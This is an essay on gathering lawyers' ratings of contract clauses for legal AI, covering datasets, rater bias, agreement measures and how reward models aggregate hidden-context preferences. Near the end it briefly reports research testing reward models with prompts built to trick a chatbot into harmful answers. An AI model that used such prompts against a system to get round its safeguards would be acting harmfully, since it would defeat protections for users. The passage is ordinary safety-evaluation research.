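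Three LLM judges scored each clause, then ranked one another's assessments with authorship hidden. The highest-ranked assessment became the result. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was also one of the models under test. Any bias toward its own clauses didn't help it much, since it had the largest share at levels 4 and 5. People reviewed about 10% of the outputs, including some they selected because the judges had found severe faults. Narayanan and Singh leave studies of agreement between raters to future work. The percentages therefore mostly reflect models' judgments, and it isn't known how closely lawyers would agree with them.

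Some of the nine scores also need information that a single clause doesn't provide. The models did well on coherence with the rest of the contract, but they were instructed to return only the clause, so there were no definitions or neighboring clauses for it to conflict with. Allocation of risk, one of the weaker dimensions, depends heavily on which side the client is on. Suppose the payroll supplier's cap got a 4 for risk because it lacked a carve-out for confidentiality, and a 1 for everything else. Taking the worst score would put it at level 4, even though the supplier's lawyer had omitted the carve-out on purpose. The rule prevents an average from hiding a fatal defect, but it can also make the whole result depend on the score that varies most with the deal.

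Narayanan and Singh did not tie their study to one jurisdiction either, so a rater asked whether a waiver of liability is legally sound has to guess which country's law applies.

### When the law supplies the context

*AGB-DE* (Braun and Matthes, 2024) avoided much of this guesswork by asking about consumer contracts under German law. Five lawyers from two consumer-protection organizations assessed 3,764 clauses from 93 standard contracts, such as the terms of online shops, gyms and phone companies. They marked 179 clauses (4.8%) as potentially void, meaning they thought a consumer living in Germany could successfully challenge the clause in court.

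That question fixes most of the deal context. The lawyer knows that the business wrote the terms, that the customer is a consumer, that the two did not negotiate them, and that German law applies. The size of the transaction often doesn't matter. Section 309 of the German Civil Code, for example, forbids standard terms that exclude or limit a business's liability for injuries caused by its negligence. A lawyer can apply that rule to a gym's terms without knowing the membership fee. The five lawyers found liability clauses relatively easy to assess.

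Under these rules, a clause that is routine in commercial contracts can still get a clear label in consumer terms. A commercial contract may provide that an invalid term will be replaced by a valid one with the closest economic effect. The lawyers marked a clause of this kind in a set of consumer terms as potentially void. They gave the same label to about 11% of the collection's clauses on the effect of invalid terms, one of the highest rates for any subject.

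Before the main work, two of the lawyers assessed the same small sample and agreed on 76% of it. All their disagreements were about how to interpret statutes or court rulings, not what the clause meant. For instance, the Civil Code prohibits "unreasonably long payment deadlines" without giving a number of days. The lawyers discussed these points, added agreed interpretations to their instructions, and decided to choose the reading more favorable to consumers when in doubt.

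This remedy works because one interpretation of a statute can apply to every contract in the collection. ACORD's raters could not have written an equivalent rule for the size of a liability cap, because a cap that suits the payroll contract would be absurd for the room-booking contract. But after the first sample, only one lawyer assessed each clause in AGB-DE, since a second opinion would have cost too much. Braun and Matthes therefore can't show how much the new instructions improved agreement.

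A clause's validity can still depend on who the customer is. One clause in the collection sent disputes to the court at the seller's place of business if the customer was a merchant. The lawyers marked it as valid. GPT-3.5, already an old model in 2024, classified it as potentially void and unfair to consumers, although the clause did not apply to them. The model's answer changed when Braun and Matthes prompted it to answer as a merchant's lawyer.

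The label "valid" also covers clauses of widely varying quality. More than 95% of the clauses in AGB-DE received it, and some of them are surely confusing or needlessly harsh.

### Why good ratings are scarce

Expert labels are expensive. Wang and colleagues estimate that their dataset, ACORD, would have cost over $1 million at $550 an hour for attorneys and $150 for students, although the lawyers volunteered. Spread over the 3,500 pairs that people scored individually, that is at least $285 a pair, including the work of writing queries and collecting clauses. At the same rates, giving two attorneys and a student fifteen minutes to read a deal brief would add more than $300 a pair, roughly doubling the cost. Braun and Matthes spent about €110,000, or €29 a clause, with one lawyer per clause in nearly all cases. Even for the simpler task of labeling clauses in *CUAD* (2021), an earlier dataset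 that supplied most of ACORD's contracts, law students first had 70 to 100 hours of training, and experienced lawyers checked their work.

Confidentiality can be a bigger obstacle to collecting ratings than money. The most informative ratings would come from lawyers who know the client's insurance limit, its other bidders and what it would concede if pressed. In the United States, the American Bar Association's model rules of professional conduct generally forbid lawyers to reveal information about a client's matter without the client's informed consent, and most states have adopted a version of this rule. The duty covers much more than the client's name or the signed contract.

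One client's consent may not be enough, because many contracts contain a confidentiality clause that covers their own terms, and the other party may have to agree as well. Large clients often give their law firms written rules on what the firm may do with their documents. A company that sells AI tools to law firms may have promised not to train models on its customers' work. Some AI providers' terms also bar customers from using outputs to build competing models, which could affect a firm that wants to contribute drafts it made with those providers' tools.

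Removing names only partly solves the problem. Braun and Matthes anonymized their contracts even though they were already public. Software replaced 724 names of companies and organizations, and people then found another 1,338 company names it had missed. Some clauses, such as those on loyalty programs, could still identify the business without naming it. A description of a deal would often be easier to recognize than a clause, because the facts that make it useful to a rater also make it distinctive. For example, anyone in the industry might recognize a payroll supplier with a $2 million insurance policy that had just lost its largest customer.

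Developers therefore rely on public contracts, which are not typical. American public companies must file their "material" contracts with the SEC, a category that generally excludes agreements made in the ordinary course of business. *The Material Contracts Corpus* (Adelson and Nyarko, 2025) collected over a million of these contracts, filed between 2000 and early 2023. Employment agreements, mostly for executives and other key people, made up 38.8% of the filings, and agreements for loans, shares and other financing 28.9%. Only 7.2% were for services or supplies, which would include the payroll and room-booking contracts. About 29% of the filings were amendments, some of which contain only the changed text, so a rater could not check the rest of the contract.

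*CUAD* notes that contracts filed with the SEC are more complicated and more heavily negotiated than contracts in general. This makes it easier to find unusual clauses, such as promises to deal exclusively with one company. But a precedent from a contract between two large corporations could be far too elaborate for a $120,000 software purchase. Terms published online have a different bias, because one company wrote them for all its customers, probably without negotiating them.

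Public filings can also be slow to reflect new risks. Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters’ Radar* (2026) reports that a search of public filings found just over 670 technology services and development agreements signed since the start of 2023, few of which had terms specific to AI. A lawyer looking for a clause on who pays when a supplier's AI miscalculates thousands of salaries would find few examples, as would a developer looking for such clauses to have rated.

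Using invented matters avoids many of these restrictions. The American Bar Association's comments on its confidentiality rule allow lawyers to discuss hypothetical cases, provided that nobody is reasonably likely to identify the client or the situation. An experienced lawyer could invent a payroll supplier with an insurance policy and a worried customer, then give other lawyers all the facts and have them rate clauses. But the lawyer who invents the matter chooses the facts and will tend to include the relevant ones. Raters then don't have to think to ask about the insurance, which is part of a lawyer's skill in practice.

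Models can produce invented examples more cheaply. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) describes a system that judges whether contract revisions are acceptable, using synthetic training data generated from about 400 unique examples. The synthetic data adds more wording without adding legal judgment. If none of the 400 examples involved a customer who accepted a low cap because it had no other supplier, the generated examples would be unlikely to teach a model when a low cap is acceptable.

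### Uses that don't need the deal

Ratings like ACORD's are valuable as they stand for finding precedents, because a lawyer will read the result and adapt it. A developer training a drafting model on them could first replace the amounts, time limits and party names with blanks. The five-star cap would become "Supplier's total liability under this agreement will not exceed [amount]". The model could then learn the wording the raters liked without learning a limit they had never assessed, and the deal brief would have to supply the amount.

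Ratings can also train a model to screen contracts for clauses that need a lawyer's attention. Atri tested this on data in which the model should have flagged only about 0.6% of the examples. One version found 97.5% of those, but only 17.4% of its flags were correct. In a set of 10,000 examples, it would flag about 336, including 58 or 59 of the 60 it should flag. A lawyer could check 336 clauses much faster than 10,000, and would probably tolerate the false alarms. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure here, because a program that never flagged anything would be right about 99.4% of the time. The same approach could work for undefined terms and ambiguous limits.

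Lawyers' ratings of single clauses can also be used for a third purpose, to label whether a clause is legal, provided that each label records the jurisdiction, the type of customer and the date. Braun and Matthes show why the date matters. Until 2014, German businesses generally could not charge consumers for returning goods worth more than €40 when they withdrew from a purchase. The law now makes consumers bear that cost, but GPT-3.5 still applied the old rule. A model could learn the same mistake from a clause that a lawyer correctly labeled void in 2013.

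## Why lawyers disagree about the same clause

Disagreement between raters is sometimes measurement error, and in those cases ACORD's use of a panel and averaged scores makes sense. But two careful lawyers can also give the same clause a 5 and a 2 because they have different clients in mind, and then the average of 3.5 is wrong for both clients.

### Five explanations for a 5 and a 2

Suppose two lawyers rate the payroll supplier's cap, which limits liability to "the fees paid in the twelve months before the claim". One gives it a 5 and the other a 2. How their scores should be used depends on why the lawyers disagree.

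| Cause | What might have happened | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Different assumptions about the deal | One lawyer pictured room-booking software and the other payroll software. | Keep both scores and attach each to a brief that states the assumption. |
| Different sides | One lawyer rated the clause for the supplier and the other for the customer. | Keep both scores and record the side. |
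| Different experience or house style | Both acted for the customer, but one comes from a firm that never accepts less than three years' fees. | Decide whose standard the model should follow, or give the model the firm's playbook. |
| Different readings of the words | The customer pays monthly, and the leak happens in the second month. One lawyer thinks the cap is still a full year's fees, and the other thinks it is the $20,000 paid so far. | Record both readings and mark the clause as unclear. |
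| Plain error | One lawyer missed a later clause that exempts leaked data from the cap. | Correct the score. |

Collecting more ratings reduces the effect of careless mistakes, because different people's mistakes tend to cancel out. But when lawyers disagree because they picture different deals, more ratings only give a better estimate of how many of them think first of a particular deal, such as a contract for room-booking software.

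The developer can't tell from the scores alone why raters disagree. Raters could explain this with little effort by writing one sentence about the deal they had in mind and another about what would change their score.

### How an assigned side changes a lawyer's judgment

Experiments with law students suggest that it is hard for lawyers to set the client aside and rate a clause neutrally. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) used a classroom exercise with 391 students at two leading American law schools. In groups of three, the students argued a real insider-trading case as the government's lawyer, the defendant's lawyer and the judge. Spamann assigned the roles at random, so the lawyers on the two sides should have held similar views beforehand. After the exercise, Spamann used an anonymous survey to ask everyone who would win in the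 Supreme Court.

Half of the students playing the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with a fifth of those playing the defendant's lawyers and 40% of those playing judges. Most students had learned their role no more than about 40 minutes before predicting, but the gap between the two sides was about as large in the one class that had known for five days.

In the last two semesters, half of the students also saw a reminder that they were no longer advocates and should answer as a "neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points among students who saw the reminder and 31 among the others who had received their roles in class. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the reminder clearly didn't eliminate the gap.

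Spending more time on a case doesn't solve this either. In *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, Eigen and Listokin (2012) surveyed students after moot court competitions at four American law schools over two years. The students had typically spent more than 30 hours on the case, yet they overwhelmingly thought the law favored their assigned side. The more overconfident students were also worse advocates, according to their legal writing instructors.

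These students were predicting the result of a lawsuit, which has one right answer, whereas the supplier's and customer's lawyers can rate a cap differently and both be right. The experiments are more relevant to questions that should have the same answer for both sides, such as whether a court would enforce the cap or whether twelve months' fees is normal in the market. A developer who wants reliable labels on those questions should ask lawyers who represent neither side, or equal numbers from each side.

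Asking whether a clause is "fair" is even riskier. Stark and Milyavsky describe earlier research in which lawyers and law students made self-serving judgments of fairness and overconfident predictions.

Spamann reports that Babcock and colleagues eliminated the bias in a 1997 experiment by asking participants to write down the weaknesses of their own case. Those participants weren't lawyers, and the dispute was about facts rather than law. Still, it would take little effort to ask raters for the other side's best objection to a clause before they score it.

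### When the words mean different things to different readers

Lawyers can also disagree about what a clause means before they judge its quality. *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, 2008) tested this with two insurance disputes of a kind that had divided courts. In one, workers had inhaled contaminated sand, and the question was whether "pollution" had caused their illness. The other was about whether "earth movement" had caused the damage to a house shaken by blasting for a neighboring ski lodge.

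Each of 120 people waiting at a park concession stand and 64 judges at a conference considered one of two disputes. They answered yes, no or can't decide, then estimated how many people out of a hundred would agree. The judges made separate estimates for laypeople and for other judges.

| Judge's answer | Pollution: share of judges | Pollution: their estimate of agreement among judges | Earth movement: share of judges | Earth movement: their estimate of agreement among judges |
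|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 12% | 70% | 23% | 71% |
| No | 61% | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| Can't decide | 27% | 77% | 6% | 79% |

Nearly everyone expected to be in a large majority, including the four judges out of 33 who thought the sand was pollution. Based on these figures, two judges picked at random would have given the same answer about 44% of the time on pollution and 54% on earth movement. The laypeople split almost evenly between yes and no on both questions, and each side expected more than 60% of people to agree with it.

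Half of the laypeople read a version in which "yes" meant that the insurer had to pay, and the other half read one in which "yes" meant that it didn't. On the pollution question, 14 out of 30 said yes in the first version and 13 out of 30 in the second, so the disagreement wasn't about whose side to take.

Solan and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, so most contract language is probably clearer than their examples. *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, a large follow-up, found the same overestimation, but agreement varied a lot between items for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

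A lawyer who sees only one reading of "fees paid in the twelve months before the claim" will confidently score the clause as clear, even if others read it differently. People collecting labels would do better to ask several lawyers separately how much the customer could recover after a leak in the second month. If half say $120,000 and half say $20,000, the clause is unclear, however sure each of them is. Solan and colleagues similarly recommend that courts treat disagreement among judges as evidence that a term is ambiguous.

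### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two lawyers mark ten clauses as pass or fail. They both pass eight and disagree on the other two, so their raw agreement is 80%. But 18 of their 20 marks are passes, so they would have agreed about as often if they had assigned those marks at random.

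Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two lawyers disagreed on 2 clauses out of 10, so the observed disagreement is 0.2. The expected disagreement is the probability that two marks drawn at random from all 20 would differ, which is 2 × (18/20) × (2/19), or about 0.19. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.19, or about −0.06, slightly worse than chance.

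Now suppose they had both passed four clauses, both failed four and disagreed on two. Raw agreement would still be 80%, but the expected disagreement would rise to 0.53 and alpha to 0.62. For star ratings, researchers usually measure disagreement by the squared difference between the scores, rather than by whether they match, so a disagreement between 5 and 1 counts sixteen times as much as one between 5 and 4.

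Krippendorff's standard is an alpha of at least 0.8, with 0.667 to 0.8 enough for tentative conclusions, as *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) notes. Other scales are less strict. When that study's raters classified how courts reason, they reached 0.65 on a related measure, Cohen's kappa, which a widely used scale labels "substantial agreement". *GreekBarBench* (2025) also uses "substantial" for an alpha of 0.74 between two Greek lawyers who scored models' answers to bar exam questions, although by Krippendorff's standard that alpha supports only tentative conclusions.

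Measured agreement can depend as much on the choice of measure as on the raters. In *LEXam* (2025), legal experts graded answers to law exams from 0 to 10. Their grades had a correlation of 0.70, a weighted kappa of 0.49 and an average gap of 1.95 points. Correlation tends to make agreement look strongest because it ignores consistent differences in strictness. It would be perfect even if one grader always gave two points less than the other.

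Similar agreement figures from different studies can also measure different things. In *Contract Discovery* (Borchmann, Wiśniewski and colleagues, 2019), ten annotators highlighted particular types of clause in legal documents, and their agreement was 0.76. That figure measures how far the highlighted passages overlapped, with no correction for chance, so it isn't equivalent to the Greek lawyers' 0.74. Neither figure can be soundly ranked against ACORD's 21% disagreement or JudgmentBench's 66.2% agreement, because the raters answered different questions on different scales.

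### Agreement depends on the question

Lawyers agree closely on what a contract says if they have time to check. In *MAUD*, Wang, Scardigli and colleagues (2023) had law students and lawyers answer multiple-choice questions about 152 merger agreements. The hardest questions included those on the "material adverse effect" clause, which defines how badly the target company's business must suffer before the buyer can walk away. One question is whether the clause covers events that "could" reasonably be expected to do such harm, or only those that "would".

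An outside attorney answered the dataset's questions for ten randomly chosen agreements and differed from the dataset on 3 of 440 answers. After talking to the team, the attorney accepted the dataset's answer on all three. The attorney may have deferred to the team, but more likely had made simple mistakes that rereading the text could correct.

The first drafts were much less reliable. The lawyers who checked the students' work recalled agreeing with about 80% of it, but the team didn't keep the records needed to calculate agreement properly. The 3 out of 440 figure is also raw agreement from only ten contracts, and some of that agreement would have occurred by chance if most contracts use similar definitions.

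Lawyers agree much less on questions of quality. The best evidence is a study in which the same lawyers answered both kinds of question. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem et al., 2025), two lawyers rated a language model's answers to 150 questions about contracts on a five-point scale. They agreed on 77% of the scores for correctness but only 53% of those for relevance, which covered whether the answer left out anything critical or included anything unnecessary.

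The researchers, from the legal AI company Robin AI and Amazon Web Services, also tested a popular remedy for disagreement. They split each answer into small factual points, and the lawyers marked each point correct, incorrect or irrelevant and noted anything missing. For example, the answer to "What are the payment terms?" included two points: that invoices were due within 45 days, which the lawyers marked correct, and that an order form might set different terms, which they marked irrelevant. The answer left out the supplier's right to suspend its services if the customer paid late.

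Splitting raised agreement on correctness from 77% to 88%, but agreement on relevance only from 53% to 54%. This is about what one would expect if splitting reduces oversights but can't make up for an unstated purpose. For example, a lawyer whose client is short of cash needs to know about the right to suspend services, while one preparing a table of invoice dates may not.

Enguehard and colleagues measured raw agreement, and most of the answers were correct, so the two lawyers would often have agreed on correctness by chance. Some of the improvement may also come from the change of scale, since a lawyer with vague doubts can give a whole answer four out of five but has to mark each point right or wrong. Results for individual contracts were erratic. On one set of five questions, agreement on relevance fell from 80% to 20%.

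Rating a clause point by point should help lawyers agree on whether a liability cap refers to the wrong clause number, but not on whether its limit is high enough.

### Experience and instructions

A brief and a playbook don't remove all disagreement. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024), a study by the legal software company Onit, used ten real procurement contracts from the United States and New Zealand, each with a scenario describing the parties and a playbook of standards. Reviewers decided whether each contract met each standard. They acted for the supplier in half of the contracts and for the buyer in the other half.

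The measure was Cronbach's alpha, which reflects how closely raters' answers rise and fall together and is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha. It was 0.72 among senior lawyers, 0.77 among junior lawyers and a perfect 1.0 among outsourced reviewers, who do routine legal work under contract. For everyone together it was 0.92, but Cronbach's alpha tends to rise with the number of raters, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the groups agreed with each other more than the senior lawyers agreed among themselves.

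Martin and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers have more varied approaches to spotting issues, but the junior lawyers' figure is only slightly higher, so the evidence that seniority matters is weak. The outsourced reviewers agreed with each other completely, yet they found only 82% of the issues that a majority of the senior lawyers had identified. Perhaps they followed the playbook more literally, or shared a procedure that missed the same things every time. A developer who chose the group with the highest agreement would have hired these reviewers, and the model would have learned to miss the same issues.

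### Two lawyers and two briefs

An example shows how to separate the effect of the deal from the effect of the lawyer. Two lawyers, L1 and L2, rate the cap of twelve months' fees for a customer. Brief 1 describes the room-booking contract, and brief 2 describes the payroll contract.

| | Brief 1 | Brief 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| L2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

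Each rating is the sum of five parts:

rating = overall average + deal + lawyer + interaction + residual

The overall average is 3. Ratings average 4.5 under brief 1 and 1.5 under brief 2, so the deal part is +1.5 for brief 1 and −1.5 for brief 2. L1 and L2 both average 3, so neither is stricter overall and the lawyer part is zero. Adding these parts to the overall average gives a predicted rating of 4.5 for L1 under brief 1. L1 gave a 5, which leaves 0.5 for the interaction and the residual.

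The parts can be compared by squaring them and adding up the squares over the four ratings. The ratings differ from the overall average by 2, 2, 1 and 1, so the total is 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10. The deal accounts for 4 × 1.5² = 9 of this, and the leftovers for 4 × 0.5² = 1. So 90% of the variation comes from the deal and none from a general difference between the lawyers. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with squared differences, is 0.85, which would meet his standard if four ratings were enough to judge by.

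The last 10% could be an interaction, meaning that L1 reacts more strongly than L2 to the facts of a deal, or it could be the residual, meaning chance variation. The only way to tell is to have both lawyers rate the clause again. If L1 repeats the 5 and the 1 a month later, and L2 repeats the 4 and the 2, the difference is stable. If L1 now gives a 4 and a 2, and L2 a 5 and a 1, the difference was due to chance.

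Without the briefs, L1 assumes the contract is for room-booking software and gives the cap a 5, while L2 assumes it is for payroll software and gives it a 2. The developer sees a three-star gap and might conclude that L1 is generous and L2 strict, although their averages are identical. ACORD's rule would send the clause to a panel, even though the two lawyers were never more than one star apart when they had the briefs. Averaging the two ratings would produce a 3.5, which is a point too low for the room-booking contract and two points too high for the payroll contract. It would also hide the disagreement, which is the only sign that the deal affected the ratings.

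Lawyers who rate a clause in isolation may agree closely only because they imagined the same ordinary deal. If both lawyers had assumed room-booking software, they would have given the cap a 5 and a 4. The developer would have recorded 4.5 as a reliable score, and a model might then have offered the cap to a payroll customer.

### A crossed study

A researcher would need a crossed study to measure these parts properly, with every lawyer rating every clause under every brief. Martin and colleagues gave each contract only one scenario, so their results can't separate the effect of the deal from the effect of the contract.

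A modest version of the study might have six lawyers rate twenty clauses under each of four briefs, covering both sides of a low-stakes deal and a high-stakes one, for a total of 480 ratings. The lawyers should come from several firms and levels of seniority, or the study will underestimate the effect of house style. Before seeing any briefs, they should also rate each clause once and write down the deal they have in mind, which adds 120 ratings. Repeating a quarter of the original 480 a month later adds another 120 and gives an estimate of the residual.

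At fifteen minutes each, the 720 ratings would take 180 hours. At ACORD's assumed attorney rate of $550 an hour, they would cost $99,000, less than a tenth of the estimated cost of ACORD itself. The order of the ratings should be random, and a lawyer shouldn't see the same clause under two briefs in one sitting, because the contrast would make the study's purpose obvious and the lawyer might exaggerate the difference.

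Using twenty clauses also lets researchers check whether the deal changes their order. Isolated ratings could still teach a model which cap was best if the payroll brief took two stars off every cap, but not if the best cap for room-booking software was among the worst for payroll.

A developer could use the results to decide where to spend money. If differences between deals explain much of the variation in ratings, the money should go on better briefs. If differences between lawyers explain much of it, the developer needs more raters, or a decision about whose style to follow. If the residual is large, the raters probably need clearer instructions or more time. A large interaction between lawyer and deal is harder to address, because it means lawyers who know the same facts weigh them differently, and the developer would have to record who gave each rating.

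### Choosing what to keep

Most projects still reduce several opinions to one label. Martin and colleagues decided the right answers by a majority vote of the senior lawyers. Voting works well when most people are right and a few have made mistakes. But if three of five lawyers picture room-booking software, the cap passes by three votes to two, and the label omits the payroll customer's objection.

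Expert panels can help resolve disagreements because their members can explain their answers. *MAUD* sent difficult questions to panels of three to five lawyers, and Borchmann and colleagues had a senior annotator settle disagreements between each pair of annotators. This suits questions lawyers can answer from the contract's text. Otherwise, the panel has to assume a particular deal, and unless someone records that assumption, the final label looks as objective as one based on the text.

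Averaging counts every opinion, and it is reasonable when the raters have the same deal in mind and differ by a star. A 4.5 for the room-booking contract is a fair summary of a 5 and a 4. But an average of 3 could come from three lawyers who all found a clause mediocre, or from a 5, a 3 and a 1.

The safest choice is to keep every label. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* does this by publishing all its annotators' labels alongside the final ones, but the practice is unusual. According to the paper, a 2023 review of legal datasets by Daniel Braun, one of the creators of AGB-DE, found that many studies either use only one annotator or don't report agreement between annotators. A developer who reuses such a dataset can't find out which labels were disputed or why.

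Developers should keep the reasons for the labels too, since scores of 5 and 2 alone are as puzzling in a public file as they were to the original developer. The developer should ask for the reasons when the scores come in. If lawyers L1 and L2 had different deals in mind, the developer can store two labels, "5 for room booking" and "2 for payroll", and doesn't need a panel. If they had the same deal in mind, they should compare their readings of the clause and correct any mistakes. Any remaining disagreement is a real difference of professional opinion, and the developer should keep both scores.

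## What a reward model learns when the deal is missing from the data

If a developer stores "5 for room booking" and "2 for payroll" as separate labels, a reward model can learn both. Most datasets keep only the clause and the judgment, so the model has to fit one score to a clause that should get different scores in different deals. There is a proof of which ranking a model learns from comparisons in this case, and it isn't always the ranking by average quality.

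### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, write the quality of an option as u(a, z). For a contract, a is the clause, which the reward model reads, and z is the context it doesn't read, such as which side the client is on, the possible loss, the supplier's insurance, or the rater's habits. A lawyer who compares clauses a and b picks the one with the higher u for the deal in hand. The developer records the choice without z, so the combined labels show only p(a, b), the proportion of comparisons in which lawyers chose a over b.

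The reward model still has to give each clause one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that scores fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula rank the clauses by their Borda count, which takes its name from a voting rule:

BC(a) = (1/n) × [p(a, c₁) + p(a, c₂) + … + p(a, cₙ)]

Here c₁ to cₙ are all the clauses under comparison, including a, which ties with itself and so contributes 1/2. The Borda count is the average probability that a clause beats the alternatives.

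The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, each clause's predicted wins equal its recorded wins. If the formula predicts fewer wins for a clause than the lawyers gave it, training raises the clause's score, and if it predicts too many, training lowers the score. Suppose clause a ends with a higher score than clause b. Under the formula, clause a is more likely than clause b to beat any other clause, and more likely than not to beat b itself, so a has more predicted wins. It must therefore have more recorded wins, which means a higher Borda count.

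The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random, and a model flexible enough to give each clause any score. Real training only approximates these conditions. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model but has the same problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that it combines preferences in the same way.

### Three liability caps

Suppose a developer collects labels for the request "Draft a liability cap for a hosted-software contract". The lawyer acts for the supplier in 60% of the deals behind the labels, and for a customer with sensitive data in the other 40%. The carve-outs in clause B cover losses that the supplier's insurance would pay, so both sides can accept the clause.

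| Clause | Rating in supplier deals (60%) | Rating in customer deals (40%) | Mean rating | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cap of twelve months' fees | 5 | 1 | 3.4 | 0.567 |
| B: cap of three times the annual fees, with carve-outs | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.500 |
| C: no cap | 1 | 5 | 2.6 | 0.433 |

The mean for A is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. A model trained to predict star ratings with the usual squared-error method would learn these means and select B.

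Comparisons give a different winner, A. The suppliers' lawyers prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, and the customers' lawyers prefer the reverse each time, so the earlier letter wins every comparison by 60 to 40. The Borda counts are (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.567 for A, (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.500 for B, and (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.433 for C. The fitted Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. A drafting model trained to maximize these scores would write A for everyone, including the customers whose lawyers gave it one star.

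The two methods disagree because a comparison doesn't record how strongly a lawyer prefers one clause. Supplier lawyers prefer A to B by one star, and customer lawyers prefer B to A by three, but each choice counts as one win.

A lawyer who knows the deal selects A for the supplier and C for the customer, and gets a 5 every time. Without that knowledge, the best choice is B, which averages 4.0. In this example, knowing the deal therefore raises the average rating by one star over B, and by 1.6 stars over the clause that comparisons select.

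The winner can also depend on which other drafts the developer includes. If the developer adds clause D, a clumsy cap that every lawyer rates 3, B beats D every time, but A beats D only in supplier deals. The Borda counts become 0.575 for A and 0.625 for B, so B now wins, even though no lawyer's rating of A or B has changed.

Raters could exploit this method of counting. Suppose only A, B and C are on offer, and the customers' lawyers falsely report that they prefer B to C, their favorite. B then wins every comparison with C, which raises its Borda count to 0.633 and puts it ahead of A. The lawyers get a four-star result instead of a one-star result. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this incentive to lie is a known weakness of the Borda rule. A law firm whose lawyers supply many of the labels might have a reason to exploit this weakness.

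### Why more labels of the same sort don't help

Increasing the comparisons of A and B from 100 to 10,000 cuts the standard error of the 60% figure from about five percentage points to half a point, but the reward model still picks A. If the developer hired more customer-side lawyers and the split became 45 to 55, the reward model would switch from A to C for every client, even though no client's deal had changed.

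Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a stronger result, that even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which option is better on average. In a version of their example, a carve-out saves half of all clients $3,000 each and costs the other half $1,000 each, for an average gain of $1,000 a client. If the amounts are swapped, so that it saves half of them $1,000 and costs the rest $3,000, the average is a loss of $1,000. In both cases the lawyers split evenly for and against the carve-out, so the labels are identical and any training method must give the same answer to both.

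In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) study comparisons in which anonymous raters have to choose one option. An even split could mean that everyone is guessing, that two groups firmly disagree, or that everyone would have answered "it depends" if the form had allowed it. They prove that the split alone can't distinguish these cases. A different kind of label can show more about why the raters split.

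As in the crossed study, repeat ratings separate guessing from firm views. In the 60–40 split between A and C, two lawyers picked at random disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, whatever the cause. All of that disagreement is lasting if lawyers never contradict themselves when asked again, and all of it is noise if they contradict themselves 48% of the time. An option to abstain directly measures the third possibility, that lawyers need more information to answer. In simulations with 512 forced choices per question, a rule that used only those choices did little better than chance at deciding whether to average the disagreement away, tailor the answer to the person, or ask for more information. Adding repeat ratings and abstentions made the rule reliably correct.

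The simulated data matched the theory's assumptions, so these results aren't evidence of how lawyers behave. Repeated labels also can't show why a lawyer's view is firm. A lawyer who pictures the same supplier each time may label as consistently as one who dislikes uncapped liability on principle, and only a note of the lawyer's reasons would distinguish them.

### Predicting a spread of scores

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), in which the reward model predicts a distribution of possible scores for each clause. One version predicts an average and a variance, and another assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. Training still makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, but the formula now compares random draws from the two clauses' predicted distributions.

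If a DPL model recovered the ratings of the three caps exactly, it would give A a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 1, B a certain 4, and C a 40% chance of a 5 and a 60% chance of a 1. The paper also defines r² as the share of the variation in scores that the text accounts for. The variance of the mean scores across the three caps is 0.33, and the average variance of the scores for a single cap is 2.56. So r² is 0.33 / (0.33 + 2.56), or about 0.11, and the other 89% of the variation comes from the missing deal.

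Recovering the ranges from comparisons is harder than this suggests. If the clauses were similar in quality and the lawyers careless, all three contests could also end roughly 60–40. The clumsy clause D helps distinguish these explanations. A beats both B, a good clause, and D, a mediocre one, exactly 60% of the time, which suggests that the result depends on something other than A's opponent.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on chatbot answers. Raters had judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful, but the reward model's training data didn't include which standard applied. For the average-and-variance version of DPL, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 on the mixture. The lower value on the mixture shows that DPL detected the missing information without anyone pointing it out.

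They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. The ten-score version of DPL did so for 32.1% when it ranked answers by their average predicted score. When it ranked each answer by a score near the bottom of its predicted range, the rate fell to 13.4%, with only a small loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness.

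*Diverging Preferences* (2024) supports the idea independently. Ordinary single-score reward models did slightly worse than chance at identifying answers that raters disagreed about, while models that predicted a range of scores did well.

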